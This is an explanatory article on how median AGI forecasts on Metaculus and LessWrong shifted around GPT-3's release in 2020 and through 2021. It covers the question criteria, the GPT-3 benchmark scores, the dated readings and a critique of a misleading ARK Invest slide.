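# How AGI Forecasts on Metaculus and LessWrong Moved in 2020 and 2021

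## Who was forecasting AGI in 2020, and how did they record it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. In 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, posters on the discussion forum LessWrong and a few AI researchers with their own blogs were publishing dates for its arrival. In the middle of that year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than ten times the size of its nearest rivals, and many of the published dates changed. On Metaculus, the middle estimate moved almost two decades earlier during 2020, then moved later through most of 2021. Some of that movement came from people changing their minds, and some may have come from a change in who was forecasting. To separate these causes, we need to know who the forecasters were and exactly what they wrote down.

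### What the forecasters were dating

The short definition of AGI leaves a lot open, and forecasters filled it in differently, so two people who expected the same events could still post dates decades apart. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2020) took AGI to mean a system at least as good as humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He preferred this definition because it focuses on what would change society most, regardless of how the system works inside. The August 2020 LessWrong thread *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) collected users' forecasts for "human-level AGI" and let them decide what that meant. One contributor required an agent that could plan towards a goal and carry out the plan. If separate AI services did most useful work but no single system had broad competence, this contributor would say that AGI had never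 arrived, though that outcome would come much closer to meeting Irpan's definition. Another contributor forecast the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress.

Some forecasters avoided the term and dated transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is as large as that of the industrial revolution. One contributor to the thread did so because they did not know what people meant by "AGI". The same contributor pointed out that transformative AI is also fuzzy, because it could arrive when developers finish training the model or only once the economic effects are plain to see. They leaned towards the end of training. The researcher Ajeya Cotra also dated transformative AI, in a 2020 draft report that modelled how much computing power it would need and when that power would become affordable. According to Cotra's (2022) *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*,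 the report gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and even odds by about 2050. Irpan gave even odds of AGI by 2045. The two researchers were forecasting different things, so the five-year gap between their dates does not show how much they disagreed.

### How a forecast becomes a date

Each of these forecasters spread 100% of probability over the possible dates, including "never", rather than naming a single year. This is called a probability distribution. A percentile is the date by which a given share of that probability has accumulated. Irpan's 2020 forecast consisted of a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070, so those years are his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A "median forecast" is the 50th percentile, the date by which a forecaster, or a group's combined forecast, gives a 50% chance that the event has happened.

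The median can differ from both the most likely year and the average. A forecast with even a 1% chance of "never" has no average date, because "never" is infinitely far away. It still has a median as long as the chance of "never" is below half.

One contributor to the August 2020 thread, for example, started from the rule of thumb that a thing has a 50% chance of lasting twice as long as it already has. The contributor dated the search for AGI from the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956, so by 2020 it had lasted 64 years. The general form of the rule puts the chance of success within another *t* years at *t* / (64 + *t*). Setting that to 25%, 50% and 75% gives 21.3, 64 and 192 more years, or roughly 2041, 2084 and 2212. The contributor then combined this forecast with a scenario in which existing machine-learning methods scale all the way to AGI, and the combined forecast was earlier.

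In that example, the lower quartile (the 25th percentile) is 43 years before the median, and the upper quartile is 128 years after it. AGI forecasts tend to be skewed toward later dates in this way because they exclude the past but have no latest possible date. A 2025 reading of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was skewed the same way, with a lower quartile of January 2026, a median of April 2027 and an upper quartile of May 2030. It placed 2.2% of the probability after 2200.

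A median therefore leaves out most of a forecast, and it can understate or overstate how far someone has moved. Between 2015 and 2020, for example, Irpan moved his 10% date ten years earlier and his median five years earlier, but left his 90% date unchanged.

### Metaculus, LessWrong and Elicit

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks and benefits of technologies such as AI. Anyone can open an account and forecast. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that the site is not a prediction market, because users stake no money and trade no shares. They submit probabilities directly or, for a question about a date, a probability distribution. The site combines these into a community prediction, which gives more weight to recent forecasts. Each question has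 written criteria for deciding the outcome. The rewards are mostly rankings, the satisfaction of being right, and some prize money in tournaments.

Metaculus has a good record. In 2023, its community prediction beat 99.5% of entrants in a yearly forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. But the contest covered events of the coming year, and it is hard to say how much of that skill carries over to AGI. Metaculus scores forecasters only once the answer to a question is known, and it says this regular feedback makes them more accurate. Nobody forecasting AGI in 2020 had received such feedback on the subject, and most expected to wait decades for it.

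Two Metaculus questions matter most for 2020. The weak-AGI question, on the first "weakly general" AI system, opened on 18 January. The general-AI question, which has harder criteria, opened on 23 August. Only the weak-AGI question can provide forecasts from before GPT-3.

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and decision-making. According to the EA Forum's short history of the site, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, founded it in 2009 out of his contributions to an older group blog, Overcoming Bias. The people around it make up much of what outsiders call the rationalist community, a loose movement with a strong interest in probability, especially Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. According to LessWrong's introduction, many members had concluded years earlier that AI would matter enormously for humanity's future.

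That background makes LessWrong users unusually willing to put numbers on their beliefs. It also makes them unrepresentative of AI researchers in general, let alone the public. They chose to spend time on a site that had treated AGI as a serious topic since long before GPT-3 existed.

The two sites were also not independent. In the August 2020 thread, one contributor took a definition of AGI from a Metaculus question, and another compared their dates with the Metaculus community prediction. If forecasts on LessWrong and Metaculus were similar, that could be partly because forecasters were reading each other.

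Contributors to the thread made their forecasts with Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought. A user entered a few beliefs, such as a 50% chance before 2050, and the software fitted a probability curve to them. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes how users could enter overlapping or inconsistent beliefs, then adjust them after seeing the curve and the other beliefs it implied. The thread's scale ran from the start of 2021 to the start of 2100, and users could place probability outside that range.

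Each saved forecast had a time stamp and a permanent link, so it is possible to check what a person posted in August 2020 without relying on anyone's memory. The precision of the curves is partly an illusion, though, because the software supplied the shape between the few points a user had entered. Mistakes crept in as well. One contributor accidentally put probability between 2080 and 2100 that belonged after 2100, and had to post a second version. (Elicit has since become something else. Ought turned it into an AI research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, which is how most people now know the name.)

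### The GPT-3 calendar

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on a very large quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), submitted on 28 May 2020, reported that GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced a private test, with access by request, of an interface that let outside programmers send text to the model and get a continuation back. The widely shared demonstrations came in July. On 13 July the web developer Sharif Shameem showed the model writing the code for a page layout from a plain description. A week later MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) reported that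 OpenAI had begun "drip-feeding" access to selected people the week before.

Later accounts give different months for the release of GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates its unveiling to July, while Robert Dale's *GPT-3* (2020) dates the announcement to June. "The release of GPT-3" can mean the paper, the interface or the surge of public attention, which were separate events. Most press coverage came after the demonstrations rather than when the paper appeared. Of the eight headlines Dale collected, one dates from 1 June and the other seven from 20 July or later.

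Forecasters who changed their forecasts in June were therefore responding to different evidence from those who did so in August. In early June there was a technical paper with test results, which few people outside the field would have read. By August there were dozens of striking examples, a wave of newspaper articles, and a public remark from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the hype was "way too much". The examples were a biased sample. As Dale noted, people often ran the same prompt several times and showed only the best result, and most readers couldn't check because they had no access to GPT-3. One contributor to the August 2020 thread recorded a forecast after reading a magazine article about GPT-3. Another thought that many people had updated too much on it.

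A forecast's publication date also doesn't always show when the forecaster's views changed. Irpan published his post after the July demonstrations and discussed them at length. But he wrote that he had already revised his dates before people began playing with GPT-3, and that the model prompted him to explain the revision publicly. Cotra posted her draft report in September 2020, but had done most of the work between about May 2019 and July 2020. Going by publication dates would therefore place both forecasts too late relative to GPT-3.

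### Three kinds of record

The evidence about 2020 and 2021 comes from a running aggregate, a one-time thread and a set of personal statements, each of which lacks different information.

The running aggregate is the Metaculus community prediction. It has a value for every day since a question opened, and the question stays the same, so it is the best record for measuring how suddenly a date moved. But if the median drops by five years in a month, the curve doesn't show whether regular forecasters revised their views or newcomers with shorter timelines joined while earlier users stopped forecasting.

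In the LessWrong thread, identifiable people posted full distributions, usually with some reasons. That makes the thread good for finding out where forecasters disagreed and why. It is much less useful for showing how forecasts changed, because it collected them once, in late August, when everybody taking part had already had a chance to hear about GPT-3. There is no matching thread from April to compare it with. A few contributors revised their numbers during the discussion, and at least one posted a new median a year later, but these revisions allow only a very partial before-and-after comparison.

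Personal statements come closest to recording a change of mind. Irpan compared his own 2015 and 2020 forecasts of the same event, so the difference could not have come from new forecasters joining. One problem is that people whose dates have moved by a decade are more likely to write a blog post about it than people whose dates haven't changed, so a collection of these statements will probably exaggerate how far the typical researcher moved.

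A statement can also compare two forecasts made years apart, which leaves out how and why the forecaster's view changed in between. Irpan's comparison spans five years, during which several developments besides GPT-3 surprised him, so his numbers don't show how much of the shift happened in the summer of 2020. He also admitted that both the years and the size of the shift came from gut feeling. Cotra mentioned that her probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" while she worked on her report.

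## What did the two Metaculus AGI questions ask?

Metaculus needs criteria that people can check, so both of its AGI questions replaced "human-level ability" with a short list of tests. On the weak-AGI question, forecasters predicted when a single system would first be able to pass a Turing test, score 90% on a test of language understanding, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admission exam) and learn an old video game. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do an ordinary job.

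Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's wording from March 2023, including the remark that a typical college-educated person could easily complete every test. The four tests were the same in 2020, but the text then defined a system that passed them as "an artificial general intelligence". The 2023 text uses only "AI system", and its title uses "weakly general". People who forecast in 2020 therefore saw a fairly modest list of tests under the name AGI.

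### The four tests and GPT-3

The weak-AGI question required a system to "reliably" pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a LessWrong post written after GPT-4's release, the final had four judges, four bots and four humans. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2018 winner, Mitsuku, took bronze and was not close to winning silver. The post's author considers this the hardest of the four tests because the judges are adversaries who can keep probing any weakness they find.

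The author also noticed that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by bad luck. If each of the four judges gave one verdict and could only guess, the bot would fool at least two of them about 69% of the time (11 in 16). The question didn't define "reliably", so forecasters had to decide how many wins would be enough.

The competition dropped these judges in 2019, its last year, so GPT-3 never faced them. GPT-3's fluent writing made it easier to imagine a model passing, but 25 minutes of hostile questioning is a much harder test than producing a passage that a user picks out to share.

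GPT-3 was most relevant to the language test, because OpenAI had published the model's scores on it. The test is a harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," people know that "they" means the councilmen, and that it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" became "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so the challenge's designers hoped that a program would need common sense to get both right.

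Metaculus named the Winogrande data set as one acceptable version, and the weak-AGI question required a score of at least 90%. *WinoGrande* (2019) reported that people scored 94.0% on the data set and that the best model, RoBERTa, scored 79.1%. Each problem has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI reported scores on Winogrande of 70.2% when the model saw no examples, 73.2% when it saw one and 77.7% when it saw several. RoBERTa had already done slightly better, and T5 had reached 84.6%, but developers had trained those models on Winogrande problems, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its input. *WinoGrande* had estimated that models trained on such problems would need more than 118,000 of them to match people, nearly three times as many as the data set contained. The GPT-3 paper showed the score rising fairly smoothly as the models got larger, so a forecaster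 could now project a score of 90% just by assuming a larger model.

GPT-3 came even closer on the original Winograd problems, with a best score of 89.7%. Even a score of 90% on these problems would not have counted, because the question required a "robust" version of the test. Some of the original problems were also in GPT-3's training data, although OpenAI thought this had little effect on the score.

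Later results suggest that the 90% bar was a poor measure of common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reported that a system called UNICORN had scored 91.2% on Winogrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". Many of the problems could be solved by word association. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the program has to choose which of them had "terrible nerves". GPT-4 is a much more capable general model, but *WinoWhat* (2025) gives its score as 87.5%. The weak-AGI question was still open on Metaculus in November 2025, years after UNICORN's result.

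For the SAT test, a system had to match the 75th percentile of students, a score of 600 in 2016, working from images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. GPT-3 took only text, so it couldn't sit the exam in this form. OpenAI tested it on SAT problems, but these were verbal analogies. Its arithmetic results were more relevant, as it reliably added and subtracted two-digit numbers and was usually right with three digits, a big jump from the next-largest model in the paper. That might have encouraged a forecaster, although SAT mathematics involves much more than arithmetic. The training data limit was another obstacle, because most of GPT-3's training set came from web pages filtered only for quality, and it would be hard to prove that they included fewer than ten SAT exams.

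The video game was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to make long sequences of correct moves before scoring any points. A system had to learn it from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. GPT-3 had no direct bearing on this requirement because it could not see the screen or press a button. One forecaster who discussed the question in August 2020 thought the game was an important part of the question, and that without it the question would describe something far from AGI.

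A single "unified" system had to pass all four tests. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game, so that developers couldn't simply attach a game-playing program to a chatbot. GPT-3 was encouraging here too, because one model could attempt many language tasks without retraining. A "confident credible statement" from the developers was enough, without a public demonstration, and the question's author and two AI experts would vote on any dispute.

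### How the date could move without human-level AI coming closer

One system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever test takes longest. The chance of passing all four by a given year can't be higher than the chance of passing the hardest one by then.

Suppose that in May 2020 a forecaster gave a 90% chance that a system would pass the Winograd test by 2035, 80% each for the SAT and the game, and 50% for the Turing test. Their forecast for all four could be at most 50%. If they then raised the Winograd test to 99% because of GPT-3's Winogrande score, that limit would stay the same. But if they raised the Turing test to 70% because of GPT-3's fluent writing, the limit would rise to 70%, and their median date for all four could move years earlier.

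This forecaster has changed their mind about chatbots, but perhaps not about when AI could do 95% of economically valuable work, which was Irpan's definition of AGI. Two of the four tests were language tests, so the weak-AGI date was unusually sensitive to GPT-3, a language model. But a forecaster who expected AI to pass the game test last had little reason to move their date.

### Barnett's harder question

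By August 2020, some forecasters thought Metaculus needed a definition closer to what people usually meant by AGI. They were helping a user named Matthew Barnett draft one and inviting others to comment. Barnett (2020) opened the general-AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, 87 days after OpenAI submitted the GPT-3 paper, so it has no forecasts from before the paper.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where users trade with play money, gives a later version of the criteria. A system has to do the following:

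- pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
- control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields of expertise, with no field below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, getting each one right with a single answer.

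The system must also be unified, in the same sense as before, but the human standard is much higher. A typical graduate could easily complete the tests in the weak-AGI question, while these tests need only be completable by "at least some humans". Few people could answer expert questions across dozens of fields and also pass a programming interview.

The robot requirement is the biggest difference between the two questions. A language model could improve for years without getting any closer to building a model car, so someone impressed by GPT-3 had less reason to change their date for the question with the robot than for the weak-AGI question.

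Barnett's question is easier in some respects. It requires only one successful Turing test, so there is no need to decide what counts as "reliably". The question doesn't include a video game, and it doesn't limit hours of practice or the number of SAT exams in the training data. A system could therefore meet the general-AI criteria before any system meets the weak-AGI criteria, though this is unlikely.

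The wording also seems to have changed after the question opened in August 2020. The instructions specify a "circa-2021" model car, which would have been an odd phrase to use at that time. Early forecasters may have been answering a somewhat different question from the one now under that title.

### Did forecasters read the criteria?

In the August 2020 discussion, one participant warned that the weak-AGI criteria were very different from the standard meaning of AGI, human-level AI or transformative AI, and said it was unclear how many forecasters had read the fine print. In *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that meeting the criteria was easier than being "fully human level intelligent", although he thought a system would need impressive general intelligence to succeed at such different tasks.

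Another participant in the 2020 discussion replied that most Metaculus users were probably used to noticing where a question's wording departs from its intent. This is plausible, because forecasts are scored on the wording. But the incentive to read closely is weaker on a question that may take decades to resolve, and even experienced users can be careless. One commenter complained that Metaculus was full of "glaring inconsistencies", with some stricter AI questions having earlier medians than easier ones, which shouldn't happen if people are working from the criteria.

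Forecasters treated the two AGI questions differently. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists their medians in October 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. This gap doesn't show whether forecasters read the criteria closely, because someone who had read only the titles would also expect the earlier date for the question with "weakly" in its title.

People who quoted the forecasts were sometimes careless too. In one exchange, a commenter pointed out that Metaculus' definition of AGI was considerably weaker than what the funder Open Philanthropy meant by transformative AI. The person who had compared the two admitted they hadn't read the definition carefully enough. The commenter said others had made the same mistake and partly blamed Metaculus, arguing that a question's headline ought to match its criteria.

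The meaning of a change in the median depends on how people read the question. If most users went by the criteria, a move to an earlier date during 2020 was mainly a forecast about chatbots, exams and a video game. If they went by the headline, it was closer to a forecast of AGI in the ordinary sense. The community prediction combines both kinds of answer without distinguishing them.

### Older questions that were open before GPT-3

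Two older questions about human-level AI were already open when OpenAI submitted the GPT-3 paper. Forecasts on either could show whether users also changed their minds about something broader than the weak-AGI tests.

In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked about a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The question covers only a Turing test. It opened on 3 May 2020, so it had only 25 days of forecasts before the paper.

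The other candidate is much better because it is a far more demanding test of knowledge and reasoning than SAT mathematics. On 1 December 2016, the Metaculus user Anthony (2016) asked in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* for the probability that a machine would match human experts in an exam. In the format quoted by Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The machine and the students can all use the internet. Alexander thought that an AI that passed still might not be able to take over from people, who do many things besides answering questions.

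The forecast stood at 96% in late 2025, five years too late to show how GPT-3 affected it. Another Metaculus question gives a rough limit on how far it could have jumped. Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* asked whether the odds on the parity question (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) would ever triple within two months. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces the rules, which required two of Metaculus's combined forecasts to both make the jump, and gives the example of a rise from 60% to at least 81.8%.

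Tamay's question probably opened before GPT-3, since it has a lower number than a question that Metaculus (2018) opened on 5 November 2018. Tamay's question was still open in the autumn of 2024, when users gave an 80% chance that such a jump would happen. So unless the site's administrators overlooked a jump, the odds of parity did not triple in the summer of 2020. They could still have changed a lot, since a rise in probability from 60% to 75% would only have doubled the odds.

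## How far and how fast did the Metaculus dates move?

The median forecast on the weak-AGI question was about 2050 in early 2020, 2032 by August 2020, and 2047 by October 2021. It fell by about 18 years and then rose by about 15 within 21 months, ending about three years earlier than it started. The general-AI question opened too late to show the fall, but its date also moved later during 2021.

### Readings of the weak-AGI date

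Writers quoted only a few of the weak-AGI question's daily values, and only one of those for 2020 and 2021 was reported at the time. In *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, Scott Alexander gave a median of 2036, with half of the probability between 2029 and 2059. Later in the post, he loosely rounded this to 2035–2040.

The other readings for those two years come from people looking back in 2022 or 2023. The starting point of roughly 2050 comes from a graph in The Decoder's 2023 news article, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Two EA Forum commenters gave the readings for August 2020, November 2020 and October 2021 in reply to Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a short post written while the forecast date was falling for a second time.

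That second fall attracted more attention, so 2022 is better documented. Alexander discussed it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) records the date from time to time between April and December.

| When | Median date | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | The Decoder |
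| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | comment under Leong |
| November 2020 | 2032 | 12 | comment under Leong |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | 15 | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | comment under Leong |
| Early April 2022 | 2042 | 20 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | 11 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 10 | New Savanna |
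| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 7 | New Savanna |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 5 | New Savanna |

Where the readings overlap, they agree fairly well. Leong described the 12 April 2022 forecast of 2036 as six years earlier than before, which implies an earlier forecast of 2042, and The Decoder gave October 2042 for about the same time. Alexander put the 2020 low at 2033 instead of 2032. One contributor to the August 2020 thread gave a middle 50% range of 2028 to 2045 for the scenario in which existing methods scale to AGI, and said this was closer to the Metaculus community prediction than their other estimate. That is consistent with a Metaculus median in the 2030s.

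The displayed date could also jump within a day. On 19 April 2022, the New Savanna blogger saw November 2032 at about 2 p.m. and 14 June 2032 before 5 p.m. A single reading could therefore be off by several months, which is small compared with a fall of 18 years.

The 2050 reading needs the most caution because only about 20 people had forecast when the graph began, so a few of them could have changed the median a lot. There is also no record of how long it stayed there. 2050 was late compared with what many of OpenAI's staff expected. New Savanna quotes a February 2020 article by the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive and that half of them expected it within 15 years, or by about 2035. The comparison is loose because the employees weren't using Metaculus' criteria, but the date that Metaculus users reached in August was close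 to one that half of OpenAI's staff had accepted before GPT-3 came out.

### The missing months of 2020

No published account gives the question's forecast date for May, June or July 2020, the months that matter most for judging the effect of GPT-3. The question opened on 18 January, and in August its date was 2032, so the fall took at most about seven months. It is unknown how much of the fall happened after OpenAI submitted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May.

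The date might have started falling well before then. If the first 20 forecasters happened to favour late dates, the median could have dropped during February and March simply because more people joined. If it had already reached 2040 by mid-May, GPT-3 could account for at most eight years of the 18-year fall.

If GPT-3 caused most of the fall, the fall probably came in July and August. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a retrospective from about two years later, the GPT-3 paper appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and the consensus was that it was disappointing. Opinion changed after people had spent months looking at samples from OpenAI's interface. The retrospective's author had argued early on that larger models would keep improving, and may remember the scoffing more vividly than the interest. But most of the press coverage also came after the July demonstrations, which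 is consistent with the retrospective's order of events.

Looking at the whole graph in his 2022 post, Alexander called the April 2022 drop "certainly the sharpest correction in the market's two year history". The date had fallen from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week. If he was right, no week in 2020 had as sharp a fall, and the 18-year drop must have taken several weeks or months. But he was judging by eye, and he may have ignored the first weeks of the graph, when hardly anyone was forecasting.

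One Metaculus question could have recorded the change as it happened, but only its final numbers are available. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) opened on 15 July 2020, two days after Sharif Shameem demonstrated GPT-3 writing code. Users had to predict what date the site's top forecasters would give for AGI two years later, so at least one person in July 2020 thought the date would move enough to be worth forecasting. When forecasting closed on 26 April 2022, with just over two months to go, the median prediction was May 2035. The correct answer was June 2030, about five years earlier.

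### Three ways to measure the same change

The median date and the number of years remaining until that date can change by different amounts. If the date stays the same, the years remaining still fall by one every year.

Between August 2020 and October 2021, *D* rose by 15 years while *t* rose by 14 months, or about 1.2 years. The years remaining therefore rose by a little under 14, from 12 to 26. In the 2020 fall, the passing of time worked in the same direction as the forecasters. The date moved 18 years earlier and about half a year went by as well, so the years remaining fell by roughly 18 and a half. (The table rounds this to 18 because most of the readings give only a year.)

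Years remaining are more useful for judging how much a forecast should affect someone's plans. The 18-year move in 2020 cut the wait from 30 years to 12, or by 60%. A move from 2100 to 2082 would also have been 18 years, but it would have cut the wait from 80 years to 62, or by less than a quarter. Alexander used this measure when he wrote that the releases of April 2022 had "used up half our remaining AI timeline", which is a smaller fall than the one in 2020.

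The change looks much smaller when expressed as a probability. In February 2021, the median was 2036, and users put 25% of their probability between 2036 and 2059, or about one percentage point per year. If they had spread it evenly, they would have given a 62% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2047. By October 2021, the median was 2047, so the chance by that year was 50%. A drop of about 12 percentage points had moved the median by 11 years.

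The 62% figure for February assumes an even spread. AGI forecasts usually thin out towards later dates, so the true figure was probably higher, though it can't have been above 75%. That means the drop was probably between 12 and 25 points. This is a real change of opinion, but most people would find it less dramatic than "AGI moved back by 11 years". When a forecast is this spread out, small changes in probability can move its median by years.

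### The general-AI question

Barnett's harder question opened when the weak-AGI date was already near its low. There are no published readings of the general-AI date for 2020 or 2021, and the evidence that the date rose during 2021 comes from a graph.

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 24 March 2023) pointed out how close both dates had become. In the LessWrong discussion that followed, one commenter plotted the general-AI forecasts and drew a straight line through them. On that line, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year and would meet the present in October 2025. Another commenter replied that the points formed an upside-down V, with the date drifting later for all of 2021, then dropping steeply in 2022 and 2023.

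The forecast date moved later and then earlier, so a straight line fitted to it hides the move later, and the result depends heavily on where the line starts. In the forecasts from 2022 onwards alone, the date moved 16 years earlier per year. At that rate, it would have reached the present on 31 October 2023. The question was still open in December 2026, with a median more than three years away.

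The commenters also disagreed about when the rise ended. The one who noticed the V thought the turn came in December 2021, and found this puzzling because the impressive new models didn't appear until the following spring. Another thought the data were too noisy to pick out a month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made in late 2021. The weak-AGI date fell from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 in early April 2022, so the fall probably did begin before the release of most of the models that people later credited with it.

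Dated numbers are available for 2022 and later. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the general-AI date had been in mid-2057 "a year ago", which must mean shortly before the April 2022 drop. A reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gives the quartiles just after the first drop.

| When | Median date | Years remaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
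| Shortly before mid-April 2022 | mid-2057 | 35 | The Decoder |
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 (middle half 2032–2067) | 23 | reply to Gaensbauer |
| March 2023 | about 2033 | 10 | Leong |
| Later in 2023 | October 2031 | 8 | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 7 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3 | Metaculus |

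The forecast's high point is uncertain by a few years. Forum users who argued about the 2022 drop said it began at 2052, while The Decoder gave 2057. The users may have been looking at the forecast on a different day.

The same reply to Gaensbauer gave a median of 2032 for the weak-AGI question, with an interquartile range of 2026 to 2044. The medians of the two questions were 13 years apart that day, so mixing readings from the two can easily create the appearance of a large change that never happened.

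### Did Metaculus put AGI 50 years away in 2020?

People often say that Metaculus users thought AGI was 50 years away in 2020 and only a few years away by the middle of the decade. One version of this claim appears in *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), a slide from the investment firm ARK Invest. The slide shows an expected wait of 80 years before GPT-3 and 50 years when OpenAI announced GPT-3, and it credits the data to Metaculus.

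The slide's small print describes a system that must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and do well on a test of knowledge and logic. These criteria come from the general-AI question, which didn't exist when OpenAI announced GPT-3. So the 80-year figure must have come from somewhere else, and the 50-year figure can't be a reading taken at the time of the announcement.

The fifty-year figure probably doesn't come from later in 2020, because it would put the date at 2070. The latest date anyone has reported for the general-AI question is mid-2057, and that was after the rise of 2021. If the date was climbing throughout 2021, it probably began the year earlier than 2057, which would be less than 37 years away. The first few forecasts in August 2020 might have briefly given a median near 2070, but that would be a poor summary of what Metaculus users believed in 2020.

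The weak-AGI question doesn't support the claim either. Its forecast date was about 30 years away at the start of 2020 and 12 years away by August.

Part of the confusion may come from averages. The claim circulates both as a median and as a mean, and for AGI forecasts these can be far apart. In February 2021 the weak-AGI median was 15 years away, but users also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than a century. That tenth of the probability adds at least ten years to the mean by itself. Using the quartiles for the rest, and assuming the earliest possible date within each part of the forecast, the mean comes to at least 21 years:

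0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 38 + 0.10 × 100 ≈ 21

The true mean would be even higher, because few of the forecasts would fall on the earliest possible dates. So the mean could be several decades even if the median is 15 years.

The figures on ARK Invest's slide continue down to 34, 18 and 8 years, which looks like one long decline, but the forecast on the weak-AGI question fell from 30 years to 12, rose to 26 and then fell again.

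### Why did the dates move later in 2021?

Commenters on Leong's post asked why the forecast had moved 15 years later while AI was improving. The simplest suggestion is that time passed and AGI hadn't arrived. If every forecaster had always answered "12 years from now", the predicted date would have moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2033 in October 2021, 14 months later. The passing of time therefore explains about 1.2 of the 15 years, or 8%.

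The passage of time could also have moved the median later by ruling out the earliest dates. Let *p* be the chance that users gave, in the February 2021 forecast, to a system passing the tests between then and October 2021. If no system had passed by October, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. For that date to be 2047, where the old forecast stood at about 62%, *p* would have to be 24%. But users had given only a 10% chance to the next few years combined. A more realistic *p* of 2% would have moved the median by about one year.

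Greg Colbourn, the commenter who gave the readings for August 2020 and October 2021, wondered whether the date moved later because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. This is a better explanation, because a forecaster who expected rapid progress could have taken the lack of an announcement as evidence against it. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 and GPT-3 followed 15 months later. Someone who assumed the next gap would be the same length would have expected GPT-4 around August 2021, and by October would have had reason to doubt their forecast.

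If the November reading is right, the rise started too early for the wait for GPT-4 to explain it. The date would have moved from 2032 in November to 2036 by 8 February 2021, when GPT-3 was less than nine months old and nobody had much reason to think its successor was late. The pace was also about the same before and after February. The date moved four years in three months and then 11 years in eight months, which is between 1.3 and 1.4 years per month in both periods. The readings are rough, so the match could be a coincidence, but there's no sign that the rise sped up as the wait for GPT-4 got longer.

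2021 also had impressive results. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E in January, while the date was moving from 2032 to 2036. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, didn't think the models of April 2022 were bigger game changers than DALL-E or GPT-3, yet the date moved about a decade earlier in 2022 after moving later in early 2021. The LessWrong commenter who pointed out the upside-down V remembered 2021 as a year full of research showing that larger models kept getting better. If forecasters were responding to the amount of progress, it is hard to see why they moved the date later in early 2021.

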